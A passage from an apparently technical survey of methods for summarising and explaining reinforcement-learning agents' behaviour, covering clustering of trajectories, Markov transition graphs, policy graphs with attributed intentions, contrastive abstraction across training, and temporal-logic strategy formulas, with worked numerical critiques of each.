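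Whichever formula they used, Rishav and colleagues chose λ by judgement. They explain in the preprint that they tuned it to get clusters that people could interpret, and that 0.4 gave the most numerous and most distinct clusters in the grid world. Once λ is fixed, the eigenvalue gap sets the number of clusters automatically, but changing λ changes the graph and hence the gap. Choosing a readable summary is fine, but the readability of the clusters is then not evidence that the method found divisions already present in the behaviour, because less readable results would have led them to choose a different λ.

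The graph also did little grouping in the grid world. With 16 codes in 12 clusters, at least eight clusters contain a single code, so most of the "behaviours" are just entries in the codebook. Five of the twelve labels mention exploration. Rishav and colleagues attribute the several exploration clusters to the partly trained agents, which still explored a lot, but the method may instead have split one kind of behaviour into several clusters.

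People chose the labels by looking at example frames, and some are doubtful. For HalfCheetah, the table of clusters describes cluster 1 as running on the hind legs, but the caption of a sample sequence describes it as running on the front legs. In the grid world, cluster 5 is labelled "stuck at obstacle/wall", yet Rishav and colleagues say its meaning is hard to verify by eye. The HalfCheetah cluster "initial states of sequence" may reflect how the data was prepared more than how the runner behaves. HalfCheetah runs normally last 1,000 steps and the encoder reads 50 at a time, so most sequences begin mid-run, where the encoder has little earlier context.

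Attribution has a different weakness. It always names the closest imitator, even when none resembles the policy. If the policy outputs 0.50 and two imitators output 0.10 and 0.20, the method names the second. Reporting the size of the error and the margin over the runner-up would expose such cases. The preprint claims high accuracy for attribution but gives only examples, with no figure. Accuracy would be hard to compute because nobody has an independent list of which behaviour each action belongs to. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) argues that explainable reinforcement learning has lacked a formal definition of behaviour as a pattern of actions across many episodes, and proposes one.

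Rishav and colleagues also suggest that attribution shows where the policy learned an action. A close match between the policy and an imitator is weak evidence for this, because several clusters may contain similar actions in similar states. An earlier paper, *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh and colleagues, 2023), tests the idea more directly. It groups whole trajectories, retrains the agent without each group in turn, and checks whether the action changes. One could do the same with behaviour segments.

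The journal version appeared in September 2025 with a broader evaluation. Rishav and colleagues report in the abstract that the method beats trajectory-level baselines in fidelity, human preference and cluster coherence on four environments. That is better evidence than a set of example frames. However, a whole trajectory usually mixes several behaviours, so many finer divisions might also beat those baselines. Equal-length windows would be a stronger baseline and would show whether the discovered boundaries matter.

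### When overlapping windows mislead

One way to find recurring patterns without training a network is to slide a window along the series one reading at a time and cluster the resulting pieces with k-means. Keogh and Lin (2005), in *Clustering of Time-Series Subsequences Is Meaningless*, showed that the results can be almost independent of the data. They clustered a stock-market index and a random walk several times each, from different random starts. They divided the average distance between sets of cluster centres from the same series by the average distance between sets from different series. If the centres reflected the data, this ratio would be close to 0. For sliding windows it was close to 1, so centres from different series differed hardly more than centres from repeated runs on the same series. When they clustered separate, whole series instead, the ratio was low.

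This happens partly because every reading away from the ends of the series appears once in each position of the sliding window. With the knee angles and a window of four readings, the distinct windows are (20, 40, 60, 40), (40, 60, 40, 20), (60, 40, 20, 40) and (40, 20, 40, 60). Their average is (40, 40, 40, 40), a flat line. For any series much longer than the window, the average of all the windows is approximately flat. In k-means, the average of the centres, weighted by cluster size, equals the average of all the windows, so it must also be flat or nearly flat, whatever the agent did.

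Overlapping windows cause a further problem because neighbouring windows are almost identical, and a sudden change in the log appears in many of them, each time at a different position. Averaging these windows in a cluster smooths the change into a gentle bump. Idé (2006), in *Why Does Subsequence Time-Series Clustering Produce Sine Waves?*, explains that such clustering tends to produce smooth waves because a sliding window treats all shifts of the series alike.

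The title of Keogh and Lin's paper is broader than its argument supports. The flat average constrains the centres but does not fully determine them. With four clusters, k-means can recover the four knee windows exactly, and a knee with a different swing would give different centres. In *In Search of Meaning for Time Series Subsequence Clustering*, Goldin, Mardales and Nagy (2006) tested whether they could tell which of ten series had produced a given set of centres. They identified the right series every time by comparing the distances among the centres in a set rather than the centres' positions. The centres therefore keep some information about their source series, but that does not make them good examples of what the series contains.

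Two other approaches change the clustering method. Denton's *Kernel-Density-Based Clustering of Time Series Subsequences Using a Continuous Random-Walk Noise Model* (2005) looks for regions where windows are denser than a random walk would make them. Keogh and Lin themselves suggested first finding recurring patterns, then clustering only those. Both approaches leave much of the series unclustered, whereas ordinary k-means assigns every window to a cluster.

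The arithmetic applies to raw windows that overlap almost completely and to centres that are averages of those windows. It does not apply to pre-cut segments, or directly to the codebook of Rishav and colleagues, whose encoder transforms the data before choosing codes. But the encoder's inputs at neighbouring steps still overlap heavily, so Keogh and Lin's comparison is worth adapting. This would mean training the codebook several times on each of two agents' logs, then checking whether the groupings differ more between the agents than between runs on the same agent. Comparing the raw code vectors would not work, because each training run can arrange them differently. A fairer comparison would check which steps each codebook groups together in a fixed set of trajectories.

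### Choosing the window and the alphabet

The shortest event that matters to the explanation limits how long a window can be. Following a repeating movement takes more than two windows per cycle. The knee's cycle of four readings spans exactly two windows of two readings, and it remained visible because of its shape. In the same windows, a cycle of 20, 60, 60, 20 would average 40 every time and not show up. If a robot takes a stride every half second and its sensors record 50 readings a second, a stride lasts 25 readings, and windows should be shorter than 12. A simple extra check is to start the first window one reading later. If the letters then suggest a different pattern, the window is too long.

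More letters preserve more detail but make the result more sensitive to small changes. With four letters, the lowest SAX threshold for the knee is 30.5 degrees, so a window averaging 30 needs to rise by only half a degree to change letter. With three letters, the lowest threshold is 33.9 degrees. A large alphabet also needs more data. There are 256 possible transitions between 16 codes and 16,384 between 128. Rishav and colleagues list 900 sequences of 60 steps for Seaquest, or 54,000 steps, which is only about three for each of the 16,384 transitions. Most of these transitions will never occur, but the estimated frequencies of the rarer ones that do will be very uncertain.

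Choosing the settings whose symbols are easiest to predict can favour symbols that leave out the agent's movement. With windows of four, the knee's next letter is always "b", so a summary can predict it perfectly without showing how the knee moved. Settings should be compared on a target that does not change with the alphabet, such as the agent's actual next action in runs not used to build the summary. Reconstruction error does not depend on the alphabet either, but it may not separate the candidates, as happened with the codebooks of 16 to 128 codes.

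To test sensitivity, the analyst should write down the claim before varying the settings. For the claim "the agent slows down before each door", the analyst could try five window lengths with each of four alphabet sizes and count how many of the twenty summaries support it. A claim that holds in eighteen is much safer than one that holds in three. Methods that start from random numbers, including k-means and the VQ-VAE, also need several runs with the same settings. If the analyst picks the most readable of the twenty summaries, a fair test of it needs new trajectories, because the old ones were used to choose it.

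One can also compare two segmentations directly with the adjusted Rand index. It measures how often they agree on whether two time steps belong together, corrected for chance, so 1 means identical groupings and values near 0 mean no more agreement than chance. The correction assumes that each time step is labelled independently, but neighbouring steps nearly always share a label, so a chance overlap between two segmentations can look meaningful. Shifting one segmentation in time by a large random amount and recomputing the index, many times over, gives a null baseline that keeps the long stretches of equal labels. If the movement is strictly periodic, like the knee's, a shift by a whole number of cycles realigns the labels, so the analyst has to pair labels from different runs instead.

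## Building a graph of states and transitions

A string of symbols can be as long as the run it came from. To summarise it, an analyst can count how often each symbol follows another and draw a graph with a node for each symbol and an arrow for each transition. Each arrow represents a transition that appears in the log, but a reader who follows several arrows in a row may trace a path that the agent never takes.

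### Counting transitions

Suppose a robot clears litter from a yard, and an analyst has reduced its log to three symbols: S for searching, G for grabbing and C for carrying. One run is "S S G C S G S G C C S G C". These thirteen symbols contain twelve transitions. Dividing the count of each type of transition by the total number of transitions from the same symbol gives the probability of each next symbol.

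| From | To S | To G | To C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 (0.20) | 4 (0.80) | 0 | 5 |
| G | 1 (0.25) | 0 | 3 (0.75) | 4 |
| C | 2 (0.67) | 0 | 1 (0.33) | 3 |

The probabilities define a Markov chain. Its main cycle is search, grab, carry and search again. A searching robot completes this cycle in the next three steps with probability 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.67, or about 0.4. A shorter cycle, from search to grab and back, has probability 0.2 and probably represents missed grabs.

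Multiplying the table of probabilities by itself gives forecasts two steps ahead. Two steps after searching, the robot has a 0.60 probability of carrying, 0.24 of searching and 0.16 of grabbing. Repeating the multiplication many times gives the long-run share of each symbol, which is 37% searching, 30% grabbing and 33% carrying.

The graph should show counts as well as probabilities. The 0.25 probability of a missed grab comes from one miss in four attempts, so its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 81%. Transitions should be counted only within runs, because joining two runs end to end creates a transition that never happened. The last step of each run can lead to a separate "end" node.

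### Paths the agent never takes

A Markov chain predicts the next node using only the current node. This can fail when a node is an *abstract state*, a group of the agent's states that the summary treats as one.

Suppose a robot carries plates from a kitchen through a hall to a dining room, then returns empty for more. A log of its location reads kitchen, hall, dining room, hall, kitchen, and so on. A graph built from this log has one node for each room. The kitchen and the dining room each lead to the hall with probability 1, and the hall leads to each of them with probability 0.5. These probabilities match the log, but the graph also implies a 50% chance that a robot leaving the kitchen will turn back in the hall, which it never does. The "hall" node merges two states, hall with a plate and hall without one, that lead to different rooms. The merged sequence no longer has the *Markov property*,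 because the robot's next room depends on where it was before the hall.

The problem shows up when the analyst squares the table of one-step probabilities to predict where the robot will be two steps later, then compares those predictions with counts from the log.

| Starting node | Forecast two steps ahead | Log two steps later |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | kitchen 50%, dining room 50% | dining room 100% |
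| Hall | hall 100% | hall 100% |
| Dining room | kitchen 50%, dining room 50% | kitchen 100% |

The test has to cover every row, because the faulty node passes and its neighbours fail. In a short log, some mismatch is normal even when the chain is correct. To estimate how much, the analyst can repeatedly simulate the fitted chain for as many steps as the log contains and measure the mismatch each time. Ten trips are enough here, because the fitted chain would go ten trips without turning back less than once in a thousand tries.

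A chain that passes the test at two steps can still make wrong forecasts further ahead. Suppose an agent keeps repeating the moves left, left, left, right, left, right, right, right. After either move, left and right occur equally often one step later and two steps later, as the chain predicts. But three steps after a left move, the agent goes right 75% of the time, while the chain predicts 50%. The test should therefore extend as far ahead as anyone plans to use the graph for prediction.

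Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, give two conditions under which merging states is safe. First, for each action, every state in a group must have the same total probability of moving to any given group. Second, every state in a group must give the agent the same observation. Zhang and colleagues call this requirement deliberately strong and note that many abstractions do not meet it. The hall meets the first condition if each action moves the robot the same way whether or not it is carrying the plate. It fails the second because the robot can sense the plate and uses that to choose its direction.

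Splitting the hall node by load fixes the graph. If the log does not record the load, the analyst can label each node with both the current and previous locations instead. This turns 12 nodes into as many as 144, each with less data. The graph can still fail if the agent has memory that the log does not record.

### Grouping states by action and value

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduces the *Abstracted Policy Graph*, which is meant to merge only states from which the agent will go on to behave similarly. The algorithm that builds the graph needs a deterministic policy, its value function, and a set of recorded transitions described by yes-or-no features. The transitions can come from training, because the algorithm discards any in which the agent took an action that the final policy would not choose. The remaining transitions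 still over-represent the states the agent visited most during training.

The algorithm first groups the states by the action the policy chooses. Within each group, it scores each feature *f* by how much the average value differs between states with and without the feature:

I = (q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀ p₁)

Here q₀ and q₁ are the average values of the states where the feature is absent and present, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of those states in the group. The algorithm finds the group and feature with the largest absolute score, then splits that group in two by that feature. It repeats this until no absolute score exceeds a threshold ε, then counts transitions between the final groups.

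The algorithm compares states by their values because comparing the agent's future behaviour would take a lot of computation. Topin and Veloso reason that two states with similar values lead to similar future rewards, so the agent probably treats them alike. However, an agent might walk forward from two states, then turn left from one and right from the other to reach equally distant rewards. Both states have the same value and first action, so the algorithm may merge them even though the agent's later behaviour differs.

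The algorithm can also fail to split a group on a rare feature. Suppose the agent loses 1 point per step, and the average value is −2 with a door open and −6 with it closed. If the door is open in half of the group's states, the score is 4 × 0.5 = 2, which exceeds a threshold of 1, so the algorithm splits the group. If the door is open in only 1% of them, the score is about 0.4, and the algorithm merges open and closed doors even though the difference is worth four steps. Topin and Veloso describe ε as a limit on how much the expected value should change when a feature changes. But the formula multiplies the difference in value by a square root that is never more than one half, so the algorithm ignores differences of up to twice ε, or more if the feature is rare or nearly universal.

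The worst-case running time is proportional to |F|² × N, where |F| is the number of features and N is the number of transitions. Scoring every feature takes |F| operations per transition. Each split fixes one feature within the new groups, so a transition goes through at most about |F| rounds of scoring. For 15 features and 10,000 transitions, that is roughly 2 million operations. The graph can still be unreadable even if the algorithm runs quickly, because the number of groups can in principle double with each extra feature.

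To test the method, Topin and Veloso invented a family of manufacturing problems called PrereqWorld. The agent must build a final item from parts that may require other parts, and it can hold only one of each. In one four-item example, item 1 requires items 3 and 4, and making item 3 uses up an item 4, so the best plan is to make item 4, then 3, then 4 again, then 1. In another example, the method produced a node described as "items 2 and 3 present", where the agent makes item 1. This matches the requirements for item 1, so a person could use the graph to check that the agent had learned them.

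With 15 items there are 32,768 states. When the algorithm had transitions from 10% of the non-terminal states, it correctly classified features as important or unimportant more than 93% of the time, and with 80% it did so 98.7% of the time. Topin and Veloso also used the graph to predict the agent's actions several steps ahead, extending the two-step test. Predictions were consistently correct when making an item always used up its parts. When parts sometimes survived, accuracy fell steadily as the predictions reached further ahead, but never sharply, which supports the Markov assumption in this domain.

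The domain suits the method unusually well, because its state consists only of yes-or-no features and an agent needs no memory. The policies and value functions also came from value iteration, an exact planning method, so the tests do not show how errors in a neural network's value estimates would affect the groups. In another test, the number of nodes grew slowly as the number of states rose from 32 to about a billion. But each log contained half as many transitions as there were non-terminal states, or about 268 million for the largest problem.

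A split on value can also define a group by a feature that has no effect on the agent's action. Topin and Veloso describe the features that define a group as those that affect how the agent treats a state. But holding a spare part, for example, can shorten the remaining work, and so raise the value, without changing what the agent does next.

### Smaller graphs with labels

*CAPS*, by McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022), produces smaller graphs with nodes labelled in English. It uses at most 500 steps of the agent's behaviour. A decision tree separates these real points from artificial ones scattered evenly through the same space, and the regions where real points are dense become the clusters that form the graph's nodes. The data include the agent's action and the state's value, so the clusters partly reflect both. Cutting the tree at a lower or higher level gives more or fewer nodes.

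McCalmon and colleagues choose the level with the lowest sum of three terms: the error when the graph's transitions are used to predict each cluster's value, the average uncertainty about the action within a cluster, and a penalty for each cluster. As printed, the formula for predicting value discounts the next cluster's value but omits the reward earned on the way there. In the corridor, the last cell has a value of 1, all from the reward for turning left, but the formula would give 0. The error term can therefore penalise a graph whose transitions are exactly right.

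People write statements such as "the car is moving fast", which the method combines into a label for each node. In a user study, people with CAPS graphs identified the agent's state and next action correctly 80% of the time, compared with 10% for the next best method. In separate tests, the graphs matched the agents' policies about as accurately as those of the other methods, so the labels may explain much of the advantage, especially as McCalmon and colleagues note that Topin and Veloso's graphs have no English labels. The small log is also a limitation, since with 12 clusters, 500 steps give only three or four observations per possible transition. A journal version by Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, adds counterfactuals, which describe what would happen if something were different.

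### Policy graphs and attributed intentions

Another approach is to define the nodes with a vocabulary written in advance. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) introduced this method for robots that answer questions about their own behaviour. A person writes true-or-false statements, called predicates, such as "I have the part", and all states in which the same predicates are true become one node. The robot can then answer "When do you move north?" with a description like "when I am south of the delivery area and have the part". Hayes and Shah applied their system to hand-coded controllers and to agents trained by reinforcement learning.

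These *policy graphs* describe the next action but not its purpose. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) extends them to longer stretches of behaviour. The method estimates P(a|s), the probability that the agent takes action *a* in node *s*, and P(s′|a,s), the probability that this action leads to node *s′*. It needs only a log of the agent's behaviour, not the agent's network or reward function.

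A person then proposes *desires*, each a set of nodes plus an action the agent might want to take there. In the cooking game Overcooked, one desire is to serve soup. Its nodes are those where the agent holds soup and faces the serving counter, and its action is "interact". The *intention* to fulfil a desire from a node is the probability, according to the graph, that the agent will eventually take that action in one of the desire's nodes. Suppose an agent holding soup reaches the counter with probability 0.9 and otherwise abandons the soup for good. At the counter, it serves the soup with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves for good. Its intention to serve is 0.8 at the counter and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 before it gets there. The algorithm calculates intentions by working backwards from the nodes where the agent can fulfil the desire.

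The graph can then supply answers to three kinds of question.

- **What do you intend to do?** The answer lists every desire whose intention reaches a chosen *commitment threshold*.
- **How will you do it?** The algorithm repeatedly moves to the possible next node with the highest intention. In one example from Overcooked, the answer was to pick up the soup, go right, go down and serve it. Because this path assumes that things go well, a second version samples random paths and reports failures too.
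- **Why take this action?** The algorithm calculates how much the action raises the intention on average. If the intention is now 0.60, and the action leads to a node with 0.90 seven times in ten and to one with 0.20 otherwise, the average afterwards is 0.69, a rise of 0.09.

The answers are forecasts of the agent's behaviour, although they are phrased in the first person, as in "I want to interact". An agent can have an "intention" in this sense without representing a goal. The graph also cannot reliably answer "Why didn't you do something else?" if the agent rarely or never tried the alternative. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues say that such questions require a causal model as well as statistics.

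Here, *interpretability* is the share of time the agent spends in nodes with an attributed intention, and *reliability* is the average intention in those nodes, weighted by how often the agent visits them. Raising the threshold for attributing an intention usually lowers interpretability and raises reliability. Suppose an agent spends 50%, 30% and 20% of its time in three nodes with intentions of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 gives an interpretability of 50% and a reliability of 0.72, while a threshold of 0.8 gives 20% and 0.9.

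| Commitment threshold | Interpretability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 90% |

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues built policy graphs from 1,500 Overcooked episodes of up to 400 steps, in which pairs of agents made onion soup in five kitchens. At a threshold of 0.5, they attributed an intention to one agent 77% of the time, with a reliability of 91%. In another kitchen, the figure was only about 15% of the time for agents that specialised in delivering soup. In a third kitchen, the graph showed that one agent never reached a position from which it could fulfil any of the proposed desires. This failure was not apparent from the pair's score of 102 points, because the agent's partner did all the work.

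An agent that chose actions at random served as a null baseline. Its reliability looked high in the few nodes where it had an attributed intention, because random moves there usually fulfilled the desire sooner or later. But it spent less than 0.1% of its time in those nodes. A high reliability score therefore shows purposeful behaviour only if interpretability is also well above this baseline.

A more basic weakness of reliability is that it is calculated from the graph's own probabilities, so any false paths created by merging are counted as real. An independent check is to build a *surrogate*, an agent that chooses its actions using only P(a|s), and compare its score with the original agent's. In one kitchen, an agent trained to work with a human-like partner scored about 108 points with that partner. Surrogates scored zero when the predicates left out the partner's position, and matched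 the original when the predicates included it. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, but this is the only plausible reading of the figures.) Yet the interpretability and reliability scores hardly differed between these graphs.

Uncertainty about the agent's next action was no better a guide to which graph would produce a working surrogate. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure this uncertainty by entropy, which here can reach 2.58 bits, when all six actions are equally likely. Average entropy was 1.57 bits when the graph included what the partner was holding but not its position, and 1.65 bits when it included the position but not what the partner was holding. The second graph produced the surrogate that worked, even though its actions were less predictable. An average over all nodes can also miss a rare decision that determines the score. In an example from Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues,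 an agent earns its only reward by going up at a green light, which seldom appears. Merging green with yellow hides this choice, yet it can give a lower average entropy than merging red with yellow, which does not hide it.

Even a perfect surrogate score doesn't show that the graph's explanations capture the original agent's processes. The two corridor agents earn identical returns, though one counts steps and the other responds to the wall. They are a counterexample to the argument in *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* (Gimenez-Abalos, 2024) that the explanations must capture the same processes if the surrogate performs as well as the original.

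### Contrasting stages of training

The designs so far each summarise one policy. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2022), in *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction*, summarise how an agent's behaviour changes as it learns. They divide the space of states into boxes and the training history into time windows, then build one graph per window using the same boxes. They choose the boundaries that best show the differences between windows.

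Their measure of difference is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. For windows *w* with weights ρ_w and transition frequencies J_w, it is

JSD = H(Σ ρ_w J_w) − Σ ρ_w H(J_w),

where H is entropy. The first term is the uncertainty about a transition drawn from all the windows pooled together, and the second is the average uncertainty within a window. The difference is how much one transition reveals, on average, about which window it came from. Suppose there are two equally weighted windows and two possible transitions. If each window always produces a different transition, the divergence is 1 bit. If one produces them in proportions of 80% and 20% and the other in the reverse, it is about 0.28 bits. Identical windows give 0.

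More boxes and windows never reduce the divergence, so Bewley and colleagues subtract a penalty for each. With *m* boxes and *n* windows, they maximise

JSD − α(m − 1) − β(n − 1).

The algorithm starts with one box covering every state. It tries cutting each box at many positions along each dimension, makes the cut that raises the divergence most, and repeats until no cut raises it by more than α. It then divides the training history into windows in the same way, with β as the threshold. This greedy search is fast, but it can miss pairs of cuts that are useful only together. The final numbers of boxes and windows also depend partly on the penalties α and β, which the analyst chooses.

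In one experiment, an agent learned over 750 episodes to steer a marker through a square maze with two walls. With α at 0.05 and β at 0.01, the method reduced this history to 12 abstract states and 10 time windows. The first and third cuts fell exactly along the walls, although the algorithm was not given their locations. A major difference between stages of training was how well the agent could get past each wall. In the sixth window, transitions from a turning near the upper wall into the area below it briefly became common, because the agent often got stuck there. By the last window, most transitions from the turning led past the wall.

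A second experiment used LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft whose state has more dimensions, including velocities as well as positions. A random policy controlled the craft for 250 episodes, then an agent learned for another 250. The method found 12 abstract states and 6 windows, and placed every boundary between windows in the learning phase. The random phase served as a null baseline because its policy never changed. The graphs showed the agent drifting and tilting too far left early on, briefly giving up approaches from the left, and finally landing along curved paths.

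Eight of the eleven cuts concerned horizontal position or speed. Bewley and colleagues explain that vertical motion changed little during training because gravity largely determines it. A contrastive summary can miss important behaviour that changes little. For example, if an agent learned to brake in its first few episodes and always did so afterwards, braking might be essential to every safe landing yet hardly appear in the graphs.

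### What an arrow combines

Each arrow in a graph of states reflects both the agent's choices and the environment's response. Bewley and colleagues write the probability of moving from state *s* to *s′* under policy *i* as

P_i(s′|s) = Σ π_i(a|s) T(s′|s,a), summed over the actions *a*,

where π_i(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses *a*, and T(s′|s,a) is the probability that the environment then produces *s′*. In their experiments, T stayed the same throughout training, so the changes between windows began with the policy. In a deployed robot, worn wheels could change the graph while the policy stayed fixed.

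Suppose a robot's graph has an arrow from "approach" to "stuck", and the arrow's probability falls from 30% to 10% between two windows. The robot gets stuck whenever it drives fast on a wet floor, and never otherwise.

| What happened | Drives fast | Gets stuck when driving fast | Approach to stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| First window | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| The robot learned to drive fast less often | 20% | 50% | 10% |
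| The floor dried in places | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| The robot learned a route over drier floor | 60% | 17% | 10% |

A log of states alone cannot distinguish the last three rows. Bewley and colleagues use data with this limitation, although they suggest adding actions. Policy graphs record actions and keep P(a|s) separate from P(s′|a,s), so they would show that the robot was driving fast less often. But the last two rows would still look identical, because the state "approach" includes both wet and dry floor. A new route changes how often the robot is on each, which changes the estimated P(s′|a,s) even though the floor is the same.

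Splitting "approach" into wet and dry nodes would show that driving fast on wet floor was as risky as before and that the robot was doing it less often. To tell whether the floor had dried or the robot had changed its route, the analyst would need a record of which parts of the floor were wet in each window, including parts the robot no longer crossed.

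## Writing the summary as logical formulas or sentences

An arrow in a graph covers one step, so a pattern such as "keeps heading for the charger until it gets there" is spread over many arrows. A logical formula or an English sentence can express it directly. A formula has an exact meaning, so a computer can check it against a log. English is easier to read, but someone has to decide exactly what a sentence means before checking it.

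### Eventually, always and until

*Temporal logic* adds operators for time to ordinary logic. "Eventually" requires something to hold at at least one step in an interval, and "always" requires it to hold at every step. "Until" requires one thing to hold at each step before another occurs, and "next" requires something to hold at the following step. The example below uses eight steps from a cleaning robot's run.

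| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery low | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Heading for dock | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| On the dock | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |

"Eventually, within steps 0 to 7, the robot is on the dock" is true because the robot reaches the dock at step 6. The same formula is false for steps 0 to 5. "Always, from step 2 to step 6, the battery is low" is true, but it becomes false if the interval includes step 7.

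The operators can also be nested. With F for eventually, X for next and G for always, one can write

F( battery low AND X( G[0,2]( heading for dock ) ) ).

To evaluate the formula, a program looks for a step where the battery is low, moves to the next step, and checks whether the robot heads for the dock at that step and the two after it. Step 2 qualifies, because the robot heads for the dock at steps 3, 4 and 5. If the interval were [0,3], the formula would be false, because the robot has arrived by step 6.

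A single stray step makes "always" false, which is a problem for agents that act partly at random. Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, therefore use soft operators with a minimum rate. At a rate of 0.7, "always" needs to hold at only 70% of the steps, so the formula with the longer interval becomes true because its condition holds at three of the four steps.

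Because the formula begins with "eventually", a single occasion satisfies it, even if the robot ignored five low-battery warnings before obeying the sixth. The much stronger claim that the robot heads for the dock whenever the battery is low would need "always" at the front.

### Choosing among formulas that fit

Any set of runs satisfies many formulas. Suppose a trained cleaning robot and a robot that moves at random each complete 100 runs.

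| Formula | True for trained robot | True for random robot | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room always contains a dock | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| The robot is eventually on the dock | 100% | 50% | 0.69 |
| The battery is eventually low, and the robot then heads for the dock for three steps | 100% | 5% | 3.00 |

All three formulas fit the trained robot perfectly. A search for a very short formula might return the first, from which we learn nothing about the robot. Sequeira and colleagues report that in the strategy game StarCraft II, the shortest formulas are always trivial because so many conditions never change.

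They break the tie by comparing the agent with a random one, an idea from earlier work by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues on inferring tasks from demonstrations. If a formula is true in a share p of the agent's runs and a share q of the random agent's runs, its score is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

or 0 if q is greater than p. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. When p is 1, it reduces to ln(1/q). The third formula wins because the random robot seldom satisfies it.

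The search therefore has a built-in null baseline, but formulas can still tie. If a warning light comes on exactly when the battery is low, replacing "battery low" with "light on" gives a formula with the same score. As with the wall and the step count in the corridor, the log alone isn't enough to choose between them.

### Strategies in StarCraft II

In Sequeira and colleagues' version of the game, an agent commands a small army and has 250 steps to destroy an enemy command centre. Obstacles may block the way, and tanks may guard the target. Two other enemy buildings stand halfway up the map, and capturing some kinds of building brings reinforcements. The most valuable is the Starport, which supplies aircraft that the enemy cannot shoot down.

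They recorded 1,000 runs from each of three agents. A handcrafted agent, which followed six rules in order of priority, destroyed the command centre in 52% of its runs. An agent trained by reinforcement learning did so in 13% of its runs, and a random agent in 4%.

They converted each step into 51 features. 25 describe conditions, such as whether the command centre has defenders, and 26 describe actions, such as ground units advancing on the Starport. To compare runs of different lengths, they turned each run into a single vector. For conditions, the vector contains discounted sums over the run. For actions, it records how closely one follows another. Each time action B comes after action A, the pair contributes e^(−gap), which is 0.37 for a gap of one step and 0.05 for a gap of three, and the vector stores the average. They then used a clustering algorithm to group similar vectors. For each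 of the two non-random agents, four clusters scored best on a standard measure of how compact and well separated the groups are.

Searching all possible strategies would have taken too long, so they filled in two templates. One, like the battery formula, has a condition followed by an action that lasts for some time. In the other, the agent continues an action until it reaches a goal. They scored every candidate by comparing a cluster with the random agent's runs, not with the other clusters, so a high-scoring formula may not distinguish one cluster from another. For example, "eventually close to the command centre" is among the top three conditions for two of the handcrafted agent's clusters, with the same rates in both.

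The table gives one formula for each of six clusters.

| Cluster | Runs | What the agent usually did | A formula found | Cluster | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted, blocked | 245 | Found its path obstructed and lost all its units | Ground units target the command centre until it is gone | 39% | 1% |
| Handcrafted, waiting | 224 | Stayed put, or captured one building and stopped | With no Starport present, ground units do nothing for about 200 steps | 44% | under 1% |
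| Handcrafted, direct | 224 | Advanced along a clear path | Ground units target the command centre until it is gone | 71% | 1% |
| Handcrafted, aircraft | 207 | Captured the Starport, then attacked by air | Aircraft target the command centre until it is gone | 100% | 0% |
| Trained, wandering | 535 | Tried for one building, then wandered | With no enemy Marauders (infantry) present, ground units target the command centre for at least one step | 70% | 24% |
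| Trained, aircraft | 158 | Captured the Starport, then attacked by air | Aircraft attack until the command centre is gone | 54% | 0% |

Sequeira and colleagues find a good match between the handcrafted agent's formulas and its rules. The "direct" and "aircraft" formulas correspond to rules in its list, but the "waiting" formula is less accurate. Under its rules, the agent does nothing only when it has no aircraft and no target that it can reach and beat. The formula links waiting to the absence of a Starport, but the Starport is also absent in the "blocked" cluster, where the agent attacks. The researchers also used the handcrafted rules when choosing features, so recovering those rules was easier than finding an unknown agent's strategy would be.

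The search found no formula for the trained agent's wandering, and they infer from this that the wandering was indecision. This doesn't follow, because the search covers two templates and 51 features and would also find no formula for deliberate behaviour outside them.

The trained agent's other two clusters contain 205 runs and 2 runs, and the table of formulas seems to have their rows swapped. The formulas listed for the cluster of two have rates of 85% and 96%, which two runs cannot produce. Those listed for the cluster of 205 show both secondary buildings destroyed in every run, yet the agent destroyed both in only 5% of its 1,000 runs. Sequeira and colleagues interpret the formulas listed for the cluster of 205 as a tactic of destroying a secondary objective and then going for the tanks that guard the command centre. If the rows are swapped, the evidence for that tactic comes from a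 single run.

The highest scores also need careful interpretation. If the random agent never satisfies a formula, the score is infinite, so Sequeira and colleagues replace the zero rate with a tiny number. Their top score of 23.03 matches a floor of 10^−10. But if a formula never occurs in 1,000 random runs, we can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below 0.3%, and a rate of 0.3% would give a score of 5.8. In the "waiting" cluster, a formula true in 34% of runs and in no random run scored 7.27, while the one in the table, true in 44% of runs, scored 1.76, apparently because about four random runs in a thousand satisfied it.

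They set aside a tenth of the runs for evaluation but report no separate results for them. The formulas therefore describe recorded behaviour, with a useful comparison to random play, but their accuracy on new runs is unknown.

### Summaries written by a language model

*From Actions to Words* presents SySLLM, in which a language model reads English descriptions of an agent's runs and summarises the agent's policy without templates. A program first captions every step, noting for example that the agent faces a locked door with a key to its left, and records the chosen action, the reward so far and the run number. The researchers put 50 captioned runs into a prompt, along with a description of the task, guidance on reading the log and a request for a concise summary.

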